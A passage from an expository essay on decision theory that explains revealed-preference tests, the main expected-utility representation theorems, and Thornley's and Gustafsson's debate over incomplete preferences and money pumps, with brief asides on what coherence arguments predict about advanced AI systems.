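the shopper could have afforded xⱼ but bought xᵢ, which reveals that xᵢ is at least as good. GARP allows such comparisons to run in a circle only if every one of them is an exact equality. In other words, no bundle in the circle may have been strictly cheaper than the one that the shopper bought instead.

Suppose soup costs $2 and fish $1 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. Two shoppers, Nora and Sam, buy the following.

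| Shopper | First week (soup $2, fish $1) | Second week (soup $1, fish $2) | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 4 soups and 1 fish, for $9 | 1 soup and 4 fish, for $9 | $6 in either week |
| Sam | 1 soup and 4 fish, for $6 | 4 soups and 1 fish, for $6 | $9 in either week |

Nora violates GARP. In the first week she could have bought her second-week bundle and had $3 left to spend on something extra, so the first bundle must be strictly better for her. The same reasoning applied to the second week shows that the second bundle must be strictly better than the first. Sam satisfies GARP because in neither week could he afford the other week's bundle, so there are no comparisons to form a circle.

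Nora's two purchases contradict each other directly, and Samuelson's weak axiom is enough to detect this. But a longer record can contain a circle through three or more bundles even if no two of them conflict, as the pizza diner's picks do. Detecting the circle requires a condition like GARP. The weak axiom is therefore not sufficient to recover a utility function, although according to Fostel and colleagues, Samuelson thought it would be.

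Afriat's theorem shows that a finite record of choices satisfies GARP if and only if it is consistent with maximising a utility function that is "locally non-satiated", meaning that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. Without that restriction the theorem would have no content, because a constant utility function would fit even Nora's purchases. The restriction also lets us say that Nora would rather spend the spare $3 than leave it, much as we assume that the pizza diner would rather keep the penny.

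The proof constructs a utility function from the record. It looks for a number φᵢ for each purchase, which will be the utility of that bundle, and a positive weight λᵢ, such that for every pair of purchases

φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ · (xⱼ − xᵢ).

Given such numbers, the utility of any bundle x is the smallest of the values φᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ · (x − xᵢ). A bundle that cost no more than xᵢ on occasion i can't have a utility above φᵢ, so xᵢ was the best bundle the shopper could afford.

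The hard part is showing that GARP guarantees suitable numbers, but the proof is short if, on each occasion, no other bundle in the record costs exactly as much as the one bought. On some occasion, all the other bundles must cost more than the one bought. Otherwise, we could keep moving from each bundle to one that was cheaper when the shopper bought the first, until we returned to a bundle we had already visited, and that cycle would violate GARP. We set this occasion aside and find numbers for the rest in the same way. Then we add it back, giving its bundle a low enough utility and its prices a large enough weight to satisfy the remaining inequalities.

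For Sam, with s soups and f fish, one function that works is

u(s, f) = the smaller of 2s + f − 6 and s + 2f − 5.

This utility function gives his first bundle a utility of 0 and his second a utility of 1. In the first week he can spend at most $6, so 2s + f is at most 6 and nothing he can afford has a utility above 0. In the second week, s + 2f is at most 6, so nothing he can afford has a utility above 1. But the smaller of 2s + f − 5 and s + 2f − 6 fits his choices equally well, and it ranks the two bundles the other way round. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into a utility function built like this. If each bundle in a record was chosen when all the others were too expensive, we can choose numbers that rank the bundles in any order.

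The constructed function is also continuous and concave, and it rises whenever the shopper gets more of every good. Concave means that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Any record that fits a non-satiated utility function also fits one with all these properties, so no finite record of purchases can refute them. A shopper whose utility jumps at certain quantities, or who dislikes mixtures, may still leave a record that a continuous, concave function fits exactly.

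## What the expected-utility theorems require of the chooser

Afriat's theorem can be applied to data from as few as two shopping trips, but it recovers only a ranking of bundles, often not a unique one. Expected utility also depends on the sizes of the differences between utilities, which a chooser reveals only by comparing gambles. The theorems that derive expected utility therefore require a chooser who can compare a great many gambles. They differ mainly in where the probabilities come from.

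### Lotteries with known probabilities

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about a preference relation over lotteries. Each lottery's description includes its probabilities, as with a bet on a fair roulette wheel, so the chooser doesn't have to estimate them. The relation has to cover every lottery over the outcomes, including sure things and lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. If the outcomes are three dishes, there are three sure things but infinitely many lotteries, because the chance of getting a given dish can be any number from 0 to 1.

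Write X ≻ Y if the chooser strictly prefers X to Y, and pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms, which Thornley sets out in full. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. The other two are:

- *Independence.* If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every lottery Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
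- *Continuity.* If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

Independence requires a diner who prefers soup to salad to also prefer "soup if the canteen is open" to "salad if the canteen is open", however likely it is to be closed. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no odds can make up for them. A diner violates it if she prefers soup to salad but would never trade salad for soup with any risk of food poisoning, however small.

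The proof assigns each outcome a utility by finding a lottery that the chooser values equally. Suppose soup is the lunch-chooser's favourite dish and fish its least favourite, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. We offer it a choice between salad and a lottery that gives soup with probability p and fish otherwise, and raise p gradually from 0 to 1. By independence, a higher p is always better. By completeness, the lunch-chooser can compare salad with the lottery at every p, and by continuity, its preference can't switch from salad to the lottery without passing through indifference. So it is indifferent at exactly one p, which is the utility of salad.

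Suppose the lunch-chooser is indifferent between salad and a lottery with a 70% chance of soup and a 30% chance of fish. Now take a lottery with a 30% chance of soup, a 50% chance of salad and a 20% chance of fish. The axioms let us replace the salad with the first lottery, which raises the total chance of soup to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. This is also the lottery's expected utility if soup has a utility of 1, salad 0.7 and fish 0. We can reduce every lottery over these lunches to a chance of soup in this way, and the lunch-chooser prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

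The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives the utilities but takes the probabilities as given. Each outcome of a lottery has a stated probability that is the same for everyone. The theorem therefore suits casino games, where the odds are known, better than planning a picnic, where people may disagree about the chance of rain.

### Savage's acts

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives the probabilities too. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) describes his set-up. There is a set of states of the world, exactly one of which is actual, and a set of outcomes, which Savage called consequences. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and *every* such function counts as an act. With three dishes and two states, there are 3² = 9 acts. With ten states, there are 59,049 acts, which form about 1.7 billion pairs to compare.

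Some of these acts have the same outcome in every state. Savage uses these constant acts to rank outcomes, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) compares them to gifts rather than bets. But many of them are impossible. If one of the states is "the fish delivery doesn't arrive", the constant act for fresh fish still serves fresh fish in that state. No canteen could do this, but Savage's chooser has to rank the act against every other act. A contributor to the discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* objects to the framework for this reason.

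*A Savage-Like Axiomatization* grants that a real chooser will normally face only a small subset of the acts. It considers the larger set harmless because we can add hypothetical acts without changing how the chooser ranks the real ones. That is true, but the chooser's preferences over the added acts must also satisfy the axioms, and its choices among the real acts don't show that they do. Gaifman and Liu later weakened the requirement in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), which shows that two constant acts are enough if the chooser isn't indifferent between them and we need utilities only for finite gambles.

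Savage has seven axioms, usually numbered P1 to P7:

- *P1.* Preferences over acts are complete and transitive. According to *Generalized Qualitative Probability*, Savage recognised how strong this was and felt "some temptation" to allow acts that the chooser can't compare.
- *P2.* If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, their ranking doesn't depend on what those outcomes are. For example, if two bets both pay soup in dry weather, changing the dry-weather prize to fish in both of them leaves their ranking as it was.
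- *P3.* The ranking of outcomes is the same whichever event occurs, leaving aside events that the chooser treats as making no difference.
- *P4.* Which of two events the chooser would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- *P5.* The chooser isn't indifferent between all outcomes.
- *P6.* If the chooser strictly prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so small that changing an act's outcome on any one of them doesn't affect the preference.
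- *P7.* If the chooser prefers an act to every outcome that another act could have, it prefers the first act to the second. This extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Ordinary preferences can violate P3. For example, a diner violates it by preferring ice cream to soup on hot days and soup to ice cream on cold ones. We can avoid the violation by treating "ice cream on a hot day" as a separate outcome, but Savage then needs more impossible acts, such as a constant act that provides ice cream on a hot day even when the day is cold.

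If we describe the rock discussed in the debate about Thornley's essay as indifferent between everything, Savage's axiom P5 excludes it. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), which restates Savage's theorem, points out that any probabilities would fit such a chooser.

Together, P5 and P6 require infinitely many states. If the only states are "wet" and "dry", we can't divide them into smaller and smaller events. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* calls P6 Savage's structure axiom, as distinct from the axioms of pure rationality. We could satisfy P6 by adding an infinite series of coin tosses to the description of the world, but the chooser would then need preferences over acts that depend on those tosses in every possible way.

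### How probabilities come out of preferences

To derive probabilities, we offer the same prize on different events. If the lunch-chooser prefers soup to fish, and would rather win soup if it rains than if the local team wins, it treats rain as more likely than a win. Such choices only rank events by likelihood. To get numbers, we divide the states into, say, 100 events that the chooser considers equally likely. If it considers rain more likely than 36 of them combined but no more likely than 37, the probability of rain is between 0.36 and 0.37, and dividing the states more finely narrows the range. Once the events have probabilities, every act with finitely many outcomes becomes a lottery, and Savage can use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to derive the utilities.

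*Analysis of Wallace's Proof* states the conclusion that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they rank acts by expected utility for a unique probability measure and a bounded utility function. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* notes that quite arbitrary probability assignments are compatible with the axioms, so a chooser that expects snow in the Sahara every afternoon can satisfy them all.

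*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) describes the axioms as verifiable by checking how the decision-maker ranks acts. If there are infinitely many acts, though, such checks can reveal a violation but can't rule one out.

### Savage's axioms and dominated acts

An act is dominated if another act does at least as well in every state and better in some that matter to the chooser. *On rereading Savage* reports that, given P1 and P2, P3 is equivalent to the principle that we should reject dominated acts. This suggests that Savage's theorem is more closely linked to self-defeating choice than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is. But Savage assumes P3 rather than deriving it, and it gives only limited protection against such choices.

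Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, describes a chooser who satisfies all of Savage's axioms but would still exchange an act for one certain to turn out worse. This can happen because Savage's probabilities are only finitely additive. The probabilities of finitely many separate events must add up to the probability that one of them occurs, but this needn't hold for an infinite sequence of events.

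Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. By P6, we can divide any event that has a positive probability into less likely events. We can't divide a single state, so each state must have probability 0, although together they have probability 1. Now suppose one act gives utility 0 in every state and a second gives utility 1/n in state n. The second act is better in every state. For any number N, the first N states have a combined probability of 0, so they add nothing to the second act's expected utility. Every later state gives less than 1/N. The second act's expected utility is therefore less than 1/N for every N, so it is 0. The two acts have the same expected utility, and the chooser is willing to swap the better one for the worse.

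*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post from April 2026, argues that such a tie arises whenever the states form an infinite list and the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms on the full set of acts, not only in certain examples. The post extends the argument to larger sets of states by assuming an additional axiom of set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity* lists the assumptions that would block the construction, including countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, and limits on the acts, outcomes or states.

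A commenter on the post favoured countable additivity, which requires the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events to add up to the probability that one of them happens, so events that each have probability zero can't together have probability 1. The post's author agreed that this solves the problem but said it means giving up the idea that every function from states to outcomes is an act.

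The practical risk seems small, because Wakker shows that the problem doesn't arise for acts with finitely many outcomes, and those include any bet that people are likely to write down. But the problem does undermine the claim that maximising expected utility is the same thing as avoiding dominated options.

### The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem

Savage's set-up also assumes that the chooser's decision doesn't affect which state is actual. This is reasonable for a diner and the weather, but not for a student deciding whether to revise, if the states are "passes the exam" and "fails the exam".

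The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without this assumption, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. The chooser ranks propositions, such as "I revise" and "I pass". A proposition's value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. One axiom requires "soup or fish today" to rank between "soup today" and "fish today", or equally with both if the chooser is indifferent between them. The theorem derives both probabilities and values, though in general it doesn't determine the probabilities uniquely.

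Jeffrey's chooser doesn't have to rank impossible combinations, such as fresh fish arriving without a delivery. But it does have to rank propositions that it can't make true, such as "it rains tomorrow", and it must be possible to keep dividing propositions more finely without end. It must also assign probabilities to its own acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that we can't make sense of such probabilities, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and that deliberation often requires them.

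### The complete class theorem with two states

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky regards Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility, but says he doesn't know how to demonstrate it simply. *On expected utility, part 4* treats the theorem as one of several that aim to justify subjective probabilities, and says it also supports expected utility more broadly.

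A stallholder has to decide what to sell tomorrow without knowing whether it will be wet or dry. Let p be the probability of a wet day. For now, we assume the payoffs are given as utilities.

| Policy | Payoff if wet | Payoff if dry | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: umbrellas | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| B: sun hats | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − p) |
| C: newspapers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Newspapers are dominated by tossing a fair coin between umbrellas and sun hats, which has an expected payoff of 2 whether the day is wet or dry, against 1 for newspapers. Newspapers are also not the best choice under any prior, where a prior is the probability p of rain that the stallholder starts with. If p is at least 1/2, umbrellas have an expected payoff of at least 2, and otherwise sun hats do.

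Suppose sandwiches (policy D) replace newspapers and pay 3 in either weather. No mix of umbrellas and sun hats dominates D, because the two payoffs of any mix add up to 4, and dominating D requires a total above 6. Sandwiches are at least as good as umbrellas if 3 ≥ 4p, and at least as good as sun hats if 3 ≥ 4(1 − p), so they are a best choice whenever p is between 1/4 and 3/4.

With only two states, the separating plane in the theorem's proof is a line, and its slope gives the prior. We can plot each policy as a point (x, y), where x is its wet-day payoff and y is its dry-day payoff. The available policies, including mixtures, fill the triangle with corners at A, B and D. Any policy that dominated D would be above it, to its right, or both. Since D is undominated, we can draw a line through it that has the whole triangle on or below it and every point that would dominate D above it. One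 such line is x + y = 6, which gives the two payoffs equal weight and so corresponds to a prior of 1/2 for each kind of weather.

We can tilt the line until it touches a corner. The line 3x + y = 12 passes through D and A and gives a prior of 3/4 for rain, while x + 3y = 12 passes through D and B and gives 1/4. If we tilt it any further, A or B ends up above it. So the stallholder's choice of sandwiches fits a range of priors, though the theorem guarantees only at least one. No line works for newspapers in the original set of policies, because the coin toss at (2, 2) is above every downward-sloping line through (1, 1).

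The prior must also give every state a positive probability. Suppose one policy pays 4 on a wet day and 1 on a dry one, while selling umbrellas pays 4 on a wet day and less than 1 on a dry one. The first policy dominates selling umbrellas, but a stallholder who was certain of rain would rank the two equally.

### What Wald's theorem takes for granted

The argument against newspapers depended on the stallholder being able to choose stock by flipping a coin. If the stallholder can't randomise and must pick one kind of stock, no available policy dominates newspapers, because umbrellas do worse on dry days and sun hats do worse on wet ones. But newspapers still aren't the best choice under any prior. So for a chooser that can't randomise, a policy can be undominated without maximising expected utility.

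The payoffs must be utilities, too. Suppose instead that they are takings in hundreds of dollars, and the stallholder needs $100 for the rent and has little use for more. The utilities of $0, $100 and $400 might be 0, 1 and 1.2. The coin toss is worth 0.6 in either weather, while newspapers are worth 1, so newspapers are no longer dominated. The theorem doesn't determine which set of numbers is right.

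How utilities compare between states also matters. If we double all the dry-day payoffs, exactly the same policies are dominated, but sandwiches are now best when the probability of rain is between 2/5 and 6/7. So dominance doesn't determine the prior until we fix how a unit of utility on a wet day compares with one on a dry day.

Wald's theorem usually concerns a chooser that observes something, such as a weather forecast, before acting. Each payoff is then an average over the possible forecasts, so calculating it requires the probability of each forecast before a wet day and before a dry one. The theorem takes those probabilities as given and derives only the prior.

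### Thornley's audit

Thornley checked these theorems and found that none shows by itself that a chooser which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems imply that such a chooser violates at least one of their axioms. Whether the violation makes it liable to pursue dominated strategies is a separate question, which some philosophers try to settle with money-pump arguments.

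Wald's theorem comes closest to supporting the argument about AI. It shows that if a chooser can randomise, has complete and transitive preferences, and has numerical payoffs of the right kind, then any policy that doesn't fit expected utility is dominated. But those conditions already include much of what the argument is meant to establish.

Thornley traces the stronger claim to a 2007 paper in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity, and confuses having no circular preferences with having transitive ones. If a diner prefers soup to salad and salad to fish, but has no preference between soup and fish, the diner's preferences aren't transitive, even though the strict ones don't form a circle.

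Thornley's critics still count these results as coherence theorems. One argued that if a theorem applies to less of reality than people thought, they shouldn't change the language to deny that it exists. This is a fair objection to Thornley's title, but it doesn't provide the theorem he was looking for.

Another reply is that deriving probabilities is a substantial result, which people miss if they know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. When Wentworth nominated *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* for an annual review, he wrote that most objectors correctly complain that von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions are too strong, but don't know about Savage's theorem or the complete class theorem. He added that those theorems have their own problems, though not the ones that many people find in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

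Yudkowsky's essay illustrates what it means to derive probabilities. A trader weights heads by 0.6 and tails by 0.7, and someone offers to give the trader 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands, in exchange for one apple. The trader values this offer at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.04 apples, so accepts it and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. The weights therefore can't add up to more than 1, and a similar argument shows that they can't add up to less. Savage goes further by starting from a ranking that contains no numbers.

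Savage's and Wald's theorems answer the objection that expected-utility theorems simply assume the probabilities. They widen the coverage less than this might suggest, because Savage replaces known odds with a much larger set of acts, and Wald replaces them with known utilities. Both also still require complete preferences. One commenter proposed using money pumps to establish completeness and transitivity, and then applying Wald's theorem. That would provide the theorem that the argument about AI needs, but only if the money pumps work.

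### More than facing options and deciding

To check whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers the sealed box in the canteen, we would have to add an entry such as "a 30% chance of soup, otherwise fish" to the box's menu. The box might reject the entry or treat it as the name of an unfamiliar dish. For Savage's theorem, the menu would also need acts that no kitchen could carry out. For the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, the box would have to compare statements about the world, including some about its own choices. Wald's theorem would need a number for how well each policy does in each state, which the box doesn't supply.

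Some choosers come much closer than the box to meeting these requirements. An insurance company routinely compares gambles, and we could offer it enough new ones to estimate its utilities and look for violations. But we can say this because of what we know about insurance companies. If the box takes soup whenever it can and picks salad over fish, its choices fit a ranking, but we can't infer from them whether the utility of salad is 0.7 or 0.2, or whether the box has any preferences over gambles.

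## Whether having to choose means having complete preferences

The sealed box in the canteen may have no preferences over gambles, but it always names a dish, and that might seem enough to give it complete preferences over dishes. Suppose we offer it soup and salad many times. If it reliably names one of them, we can say that it prefers that dish. If it names soup on some days and salad on others, we can say that it is indifferent. These are the only possibilities, so it seems that anything forced to choose has complete preferences.

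*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that completeness has often been defended with the remark that "people, in the end, make choices". *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the fact that an agent has to choose "a decent justification for completeness". A commenter on Thornley's essay pointed out that refusing both dishes is also a choice.

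### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley thinks the argument confuses two ways of lacking a preference: indifference and a preferential gap. Someone choosing between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills is indifferent, so if we add one dollar to either pot, she prefers that pot. But if she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may not prefer either one, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. If so, she has a preferential gap between them, because if she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, but she can still choose arbitrarily if she has to.

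If A is the egg, A− is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album, she prefers A to A− but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B. A large enough sum of money would probably settle her choice between the egg and the album. Thornley expects this to be common among people, but says that a gap can remain no matter how much money is offered.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson explains why the dollar test matters. If a chooser fits expected utility theory, relabeling every case of indifference as a gap does not change how they behave or make them easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that a gap must survive some small worsening of one of the options. He also assumes that if it survives some worsening of one option, it survives some worsening of the other.

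In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens treat this test as one of three related arguments and identify the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incomplete preferences. They also conclude that these arguments need not pose any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

Completeness can be made true by definition by working with the relation "is not preferred to". According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, Savage discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, and chose to work with this relation. It is complete because nobody prefers each of two options to the other, so at least one is always "not preferred" to the other. But the chooser's preferences over the egg and the album then violate transitivity. A is not preferred to the album, and the album is not preferred to A−, yet A *is* preferred to A−. A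 theorem that requires both completeness and transitivity therefore still doesn't cover this chooser.

One commenter on Thornley's essay doubted that an advanced AI system would have such gaps, because it could take the time to think about whether the egg or the album is more valuable. The commenter also found it unnatural for a system to toss a coin between A and B, and again between a slightly improved A and B, but always choose the improved A over the original. Another commenter asked why we should expect minds to arrive at complete preferences, which are only a small fraction of the partial orderings they could have.

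Three options allow 19 transitive strict preference relations, and 13 of these are rankings, with ties allowed. The other six are like the example of the egg and the album, with one option better than another and a third unranked against both. With five options, only 541 of the 4,231 relations are rankings. These counts don't show how often real choosers have gaps in their preferences, but they do mean that completeness needs an explanation.

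### What a gap looks like from outside

A gap can show up in behaviour if we watch the chooser often enough. When offered only A− and B, she may pick either. If A is added, she may pick A or B but never A−, because A is better than A−. This violates condition β, which requires that A− and B either both remain possible choices or both be rejected when A is added. Indifference can't explain the pattern, because if she were indifferent between A− and B, A would be better than both, and she would never pick B when she could have A.

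A shorter record of her choices is easier to misread. Suppose we offer her each pair once, and she tosses a fair coin whenever she has no preference. She takes A over A−, and there is a one-in-four chance that the coins lead her to take B over A and A− over B. Her choices then form a cycle, like the pizza diner's. Otherwise, her choices fit a strict ranking and don't reveal the gap in her preferences.

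*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people who supply it generally have to state a preference between two alternatives and can't answer that the two are incomparable. This can make a fully rational person look only partly rational, and the paper calls the procedure "flawed from the start". That seems too strong in general, since people can compare many pairs without trouble, but it's fair where the choice is hard.

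*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that revealed preference theory also assumes completeness from the start, so it doesn't allow for bundles that a consumer can't compare.

Aggregate data may still reveal incomplete preferences. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single number, so that some options can't be compared. They show how to reject the hypothesis that all consumers have complete preferences by using an instrumental variable, which is roughly a factor that can influence choices but is unrelated to how much people value the options. Suppose, for example, that a canteen shuffles the order of dishes on its menu, and the order has no effect on how much anyone values them. If shuffling changes what people buy, some of them can't be choosing by value alone. Exact ties in value would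 also explain the change, but only if ties were common. Beresteanu and Rigotti apply their methods to voting in Ohio's 2018 midterm elections.

### The money pump for completeness

The threat of loss might establish completeness even if having to choose doesn't. Thornley and Gustafsson both discuss a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. In it, a collector owns the egg and knows in advance that she will face two offers.

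- *Node 1.* She can keep the egg, which ends the trading, or swap it for the album and go on to node 2.
- *Node 2.* She can keep the album, or swap it for the egg with a dollar taken away.

At node 1 she doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may swap the egg for the album. At node 2 she doesn't prefer the album to the poorer egg, so she may swap again, this time for the poorer egg. If she makes both trades, she has followed a dominated strategy by her own standards, because she could have kept the original egg.

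But her preferences don't require her to make either trade. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing, and notes that it's a poor scheme for a swindler, who might end up only exchanging an album for an egg.

Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the chance of loss, under which an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the collector has given up the egg, she can't accept the poorer egg, so she keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the poorer egg to the album.

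He argues that following the rule never requires a chooser to go against a preference, assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what trades she will face, and she can use backward induction. Backward induction means predicting her later choices and taking them into account when she makes earlier ones.

Suppose she turned down X and went on to node 2. She could foresee the options there, so she wouldn't have gone on if all of them were worse than X. At least one option there, Y, is therefore not worse than X, and the rule allows it. The rule could cause trouble only if she preferred another option, Z, to Y and the rule forbade Z. But it forbids Z only if Z is worse than X. Then Y would be worse than Z and Z worse than X, so by transitivity Y would be worse than X, which it isn't. So she may take Z. If another option is better still, the same reasoning applies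 again, until she reaches an option and no other is better.

A chooser who doesn't know what is coming, or can't reason backwards, may still lose out. Thornley says we can then blame her ignorance or poor reasoning instead of her preferences.

A commenter found a problem with the rule when luck is involved. Suppose the collector chooses a ticket with a 90% chance of winning $100 over $40, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers her $39 for the worthless ticket. She should accept, but the rule forbids it because $39 is worse than the $40 she turned down. Read literally, the rule also forbids keeping the ticket.

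Thornley accepted the point and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime. Under the limited rule, the collector may take the $39. She ends up with less than she could have had because of bad luck, which gives her no reason to revise her preferences. The commenter suggested another repair: first eliminate the options her preferences rule out, then apply Thornley's rule only to the rest.

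### Whether the past should matter

Gustafsson's case against incomplete preferences depends on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether an option is rational at a given node depends only on the parts of the decision tree the chooser can still reach. By the time the collector gets to node 2, she can't have the original egg back, so it doesn't matter that she turned it down. Only her preference between the album and the poorer egg should guide her, and she has none. Taking the poorer egg therefore can't be irrational.

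He thinks making both trades *is* irrational, because it leaves her worse off than she could have been. He holds that if a sequence of choices is irrational but the chooser's preferences and beliefs are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. The choice at node 2 isn't irrational, so the choice at node 1 must be. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does later, so swapping the egg for the album is irrational even if she then keeps the album.

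This gives her a principle of precaution that protects her from the first pump. Gustafsson then builds a second pump that uses the principle against her. Suppose a few dollars either way wouldn't give her a preference between the egg and the album. She owns the egg and faces up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading.

| Offer | What she has if she accepts | What precaution leads her to do |
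|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, $1 poorer | Accept |
| 2 | The egg, $2 poorer | Either |
| 3 | The album | Accept |
| 4 | The album, $1 poorer | Either |

If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg for free. We can work out what she does by starting from the last offer. At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might accept. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave her with the album and $1 poorer, which is worse than the album, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the album, so she accepts. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the egg at a cost of $2 and the album, and she might do either. At offer 1, refusing might cost her $2 instead of $1 and couldn't lead to anything she prefers, so she accepts and pays $1 for an egg she already owned.

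One of Thornley's commenters found the principle of precaution implausible. The collector could refuse every offer, or swap for the album at offer 3, without going against any preference. The commenter compared the reasoning at offer 3 to choosing a banana over an apple because holding out for the apple carries a tiny risk of ending up with a slightly worse banana. That risk could settle the choice if the apple and the banana were tied, but they aren't.

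Gustafsson considers the related objection that if the collector is certain she would keep the album at node 2, she seems to need no precaution at node 1. He replies that his argument doesn't rely on any assumption about what she expects. The objection would work if a tie-breaking rule could make it irrational for her to take the poorer egg later, but such a rule would contradict Separability.

So the argument depends on Separability. Thornley's rule violates Separability because what the collector turned down at node 1 affects what she does at node 2. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies Separability as the critical assumption that remains even when Gustafsson's agents can plan ahead.

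Thornley also points out that Gustafsson is trying to show what rationality requires, whereas people who cite coherence theorems in discussions of AI want to predict what advanced systems will do. To make that prediction, they need a different premise: that such systems' dispositions to choose won't depend on nodes they have already passed. This premise is false of any system that follows Thornley's rule.

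Separability is somewhat plausible as a claim about reasons, since it's hard to say why an egg that is no longer available should matter to the collector. But whether a machine satisfies it depends on how people build the machine, and a program can keep a list of the offers it has refused without malfunctioning.

Gustafsson argues separately against resolute choosers, who stick to a plan even when they would now prefer to abandon it. It's less clear how much this argument counts against Thornley's rule. The rule takes earlier options into account, but under Thornley's three assumptions, a chooser who follows it never has to take something she likes less than another option still available to her.

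### Yudkowsky's pennies

In the discussion of Thornley's essay, Yudkowsky proposed using money pumps to establish completeness and transitivity, and then applying Wald's theorem. For transitivity, he would charge a chooser with circular preferences a penny for each trade around the circle. For completeness, if the chooser couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle. He didn't expect the chooser to object, since it had no preference between them.

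Thornley replied that a chooser who follows his rule would object, because lacking a preference between two things doesn't commit anyone to accepting every swap between them. The collector has no preference between the album and the poorer egg, but she won't accept the poorer egg once she has given up the better one. He also repeated his criticism of Omohundro, that a money pump against circular preferences doesn't establish transitivity.

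Other commenters tried to fix that flaw. One described a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, the chooser pays a dollar to get B and another to get A, then accepts a dollar to go back to C, and so ends up where they started with one dollar less. Thornley agreed that this works against an indifferent chooser, but not against one with a preferential gap between A and C.

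For that case, another commenter proposed offering A or C first. If the chooser takes C, it pays a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, when it could have had A for nothing. Thornley answered that a chooser who knows the trades in advance will foresee these payments and take A at the start.

The commenter then changed the case so that choosing A at the start costs a penny. The chooser still takes A, to avoid ending up with A but two pennies poorer. But if A is free and nobody offers later trades, it sometimes takes C. The chooser therefore seems to be paying to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though the chooser never takes an option worse than another available one. Someone else said that paying to limit one's options is a common negotiating tactic.

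During this exchange, Thornley said he had become less convinced that we should assume advanced AI systems will know in advance what trades they will face. Without that assumption, he thought, the pump might give us reason to expect transitive preferences after all. His own proof that the rule never conflicts with a preference uses the same assumption. Suppose the collector has turned down the egg on one occasion and the album on another, and now unexpectedly has to choose between poorer versions of the two. The rule forbids both, because each is worse than something she turned down.

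One commenter concluded that a chooser would do better to treat gaps in its preferences as indifference, because this works no worse when the trades are known and better when they aren't. Thornley answered that complete preferences don't protect against surprises either. Suppose a chooser passes up A because it expects to choose next between a better version of A and a slightly worse one. If the choice turns out to be between a slightly worse version and a much worse one, the chooser ends up with something worse than A, even if its preferences are complete.

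Gaps also matter for the money-pump arguments for the other axioms. As Thornley notes, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. If the argument for completeness fails, these arguments don't apply to a chooser with gaps, and defending the other axioms for that chooser would require different arguments.

### Memory that fills the gaps

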